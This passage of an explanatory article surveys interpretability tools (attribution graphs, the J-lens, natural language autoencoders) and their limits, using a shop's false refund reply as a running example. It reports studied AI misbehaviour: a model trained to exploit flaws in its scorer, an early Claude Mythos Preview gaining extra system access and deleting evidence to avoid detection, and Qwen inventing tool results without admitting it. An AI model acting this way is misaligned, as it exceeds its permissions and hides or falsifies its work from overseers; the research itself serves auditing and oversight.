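When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph they computed for this version of the conversation showed the same features as before. The answer was correct and the method was valid, so a reader of the trace would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

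The model also used the memorized fact about 6 and 9 in other tasks. In a list of academic references, the fact helped it predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for this fact with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in the digit they expected.

The size of a contribution in a graph doesn't show how much the answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers. One flaw was that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features related to the flaws contributed only weakly, less than other cooking features did, but suppressing the flaw-related features changed the answer to "vegetables". If a graph of the refund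 reply showed a small contribution from the passage about returns, the shop could not conclude that the model would have given the same reply without that passage.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The method also takes as given how the model's attention moves information between tokens. A graph of the refund reply might therefore show that information from the passage reached the false sentence, but not why the model drew on that passage.

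### Words behind an activation

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, at that point or later. To build it, the researchers measured how small changes at each layer affected the model's final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for an activation *h* are:

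word scores = W × J × h

*W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers' lists included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the intended answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

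Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a word's presence in the list doesn't mean the model is using it for the task at hand. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lists whatever the task. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap.

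The part of an activation that the J-lens can express in words never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activations, but it had a large effect on reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers built probes for the hidden middle step and split each probe into the part the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the first part produced the intended answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up much more of the probe, did so in 28 percent. A probe can therefore consist mostly of information that has little to do with the answer.

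For the refund reply, the list might include "window", "expired" and "denied". The investigator would know that the model had represented these ideas, but not whether it had inferred one from another, because the lens doesn't show how the words are related. Some lists also make no sense to a reader. The lens can also miss routine processing, as in the Spanish continuation. If refusing a refund with a stock phrase is routine for the model, the lists might contain nothing that explains the phrase.

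### Explanations in whole sentences

Another method from 2026 produces sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores.

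Anthropic has used explanations of its models' activations when checking the models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The explanation described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A log of the commands would have shown what the model deleted but not this apparent purpose.

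But a high score doesn't make a description true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as an inaccurate nickname can pick out the right person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The true explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations, but only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent versions of itself that contained one, two or four false claims. Guessing would have won 50 percent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still rely mainly on the score, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had warned that nothing in the training forces an explanation to be faithful.

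Researchers have reduced false claims but not eliminated them. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training that rewarded claims a second model could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead scored each explanation against the whole range of activations it could fit. In three model families, this limited the growth of unsupported claims during training.

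Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, resemble the refund case. In the first, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen sometimes invented a result without admitting it. Explanations of the activations behind these inventions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases might help the shop tell a deliberate excuse from an honest mistake. But the test kept only replies with inventions, so it doesn't show how often an explanation would make an honest reply look suspicious.

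In the second test, the researchers removed a misleading hint to establish whether it had caused a wrong answer. Another model then had to reach the same verdict from an explanation of the activations. The researchers' improvements to the method raised most of their other scores but not this one, and training beyond an early stage did not raise it either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that holds for the shop's model, rerunning the prompt without the passage is a better way to learn whether the passage mattered.

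Explanations of activations can also expose personal information. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying writers' age group or native language from the explanations than from the writers' own text, under nearly every wording of the question they tried. So the shop would have to protect the explanations as carefully as the conversations.

### Access and cost

The shop can use none of these methods on its current model, because the provider keeps the weights private and returns no activations. Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude because they worked for the company that made it. The shop could ask its provider to investigate, but couldn't check the result. As with ContextCite, it could study an open-weight model instead, but would learn only about that model. Gurnee and colleagues point readers to J-lens results for open-weight models, and *J-Space*, an article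 on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of them.

If the shop ran an open-weight model itself, the time and compute needed to look inside it would depend on the method. A probe takes little compute to apply once someone has built it, and the J-lens needs one extra multiplication per layer. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person needs one to two hours to understand an attribution graph, plus more time for the follow-up tests. Each graph also starts from one output token, and the false sentence has several.

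Writing an explanation for every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that describes the average of many activations at once. With averages over 64 tokens, the refund call would need 38 explanations instead of 2,380. Averaging made invented text easier to detect as long as the group of tokens was no longer than that text, but it hid details that appeared at only a few tokens. The false sentence about the return window is probably shorter than 64 tokens, so the shop would want smaller groups around it.

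That is a lot of work for one refund, especially since the shop can prevent most such replies by including the reason with each denial. A bank or hospital that has to justify a model's judgement, and can't replace it with a written rule, has more reason to run a model whose weights it holds.
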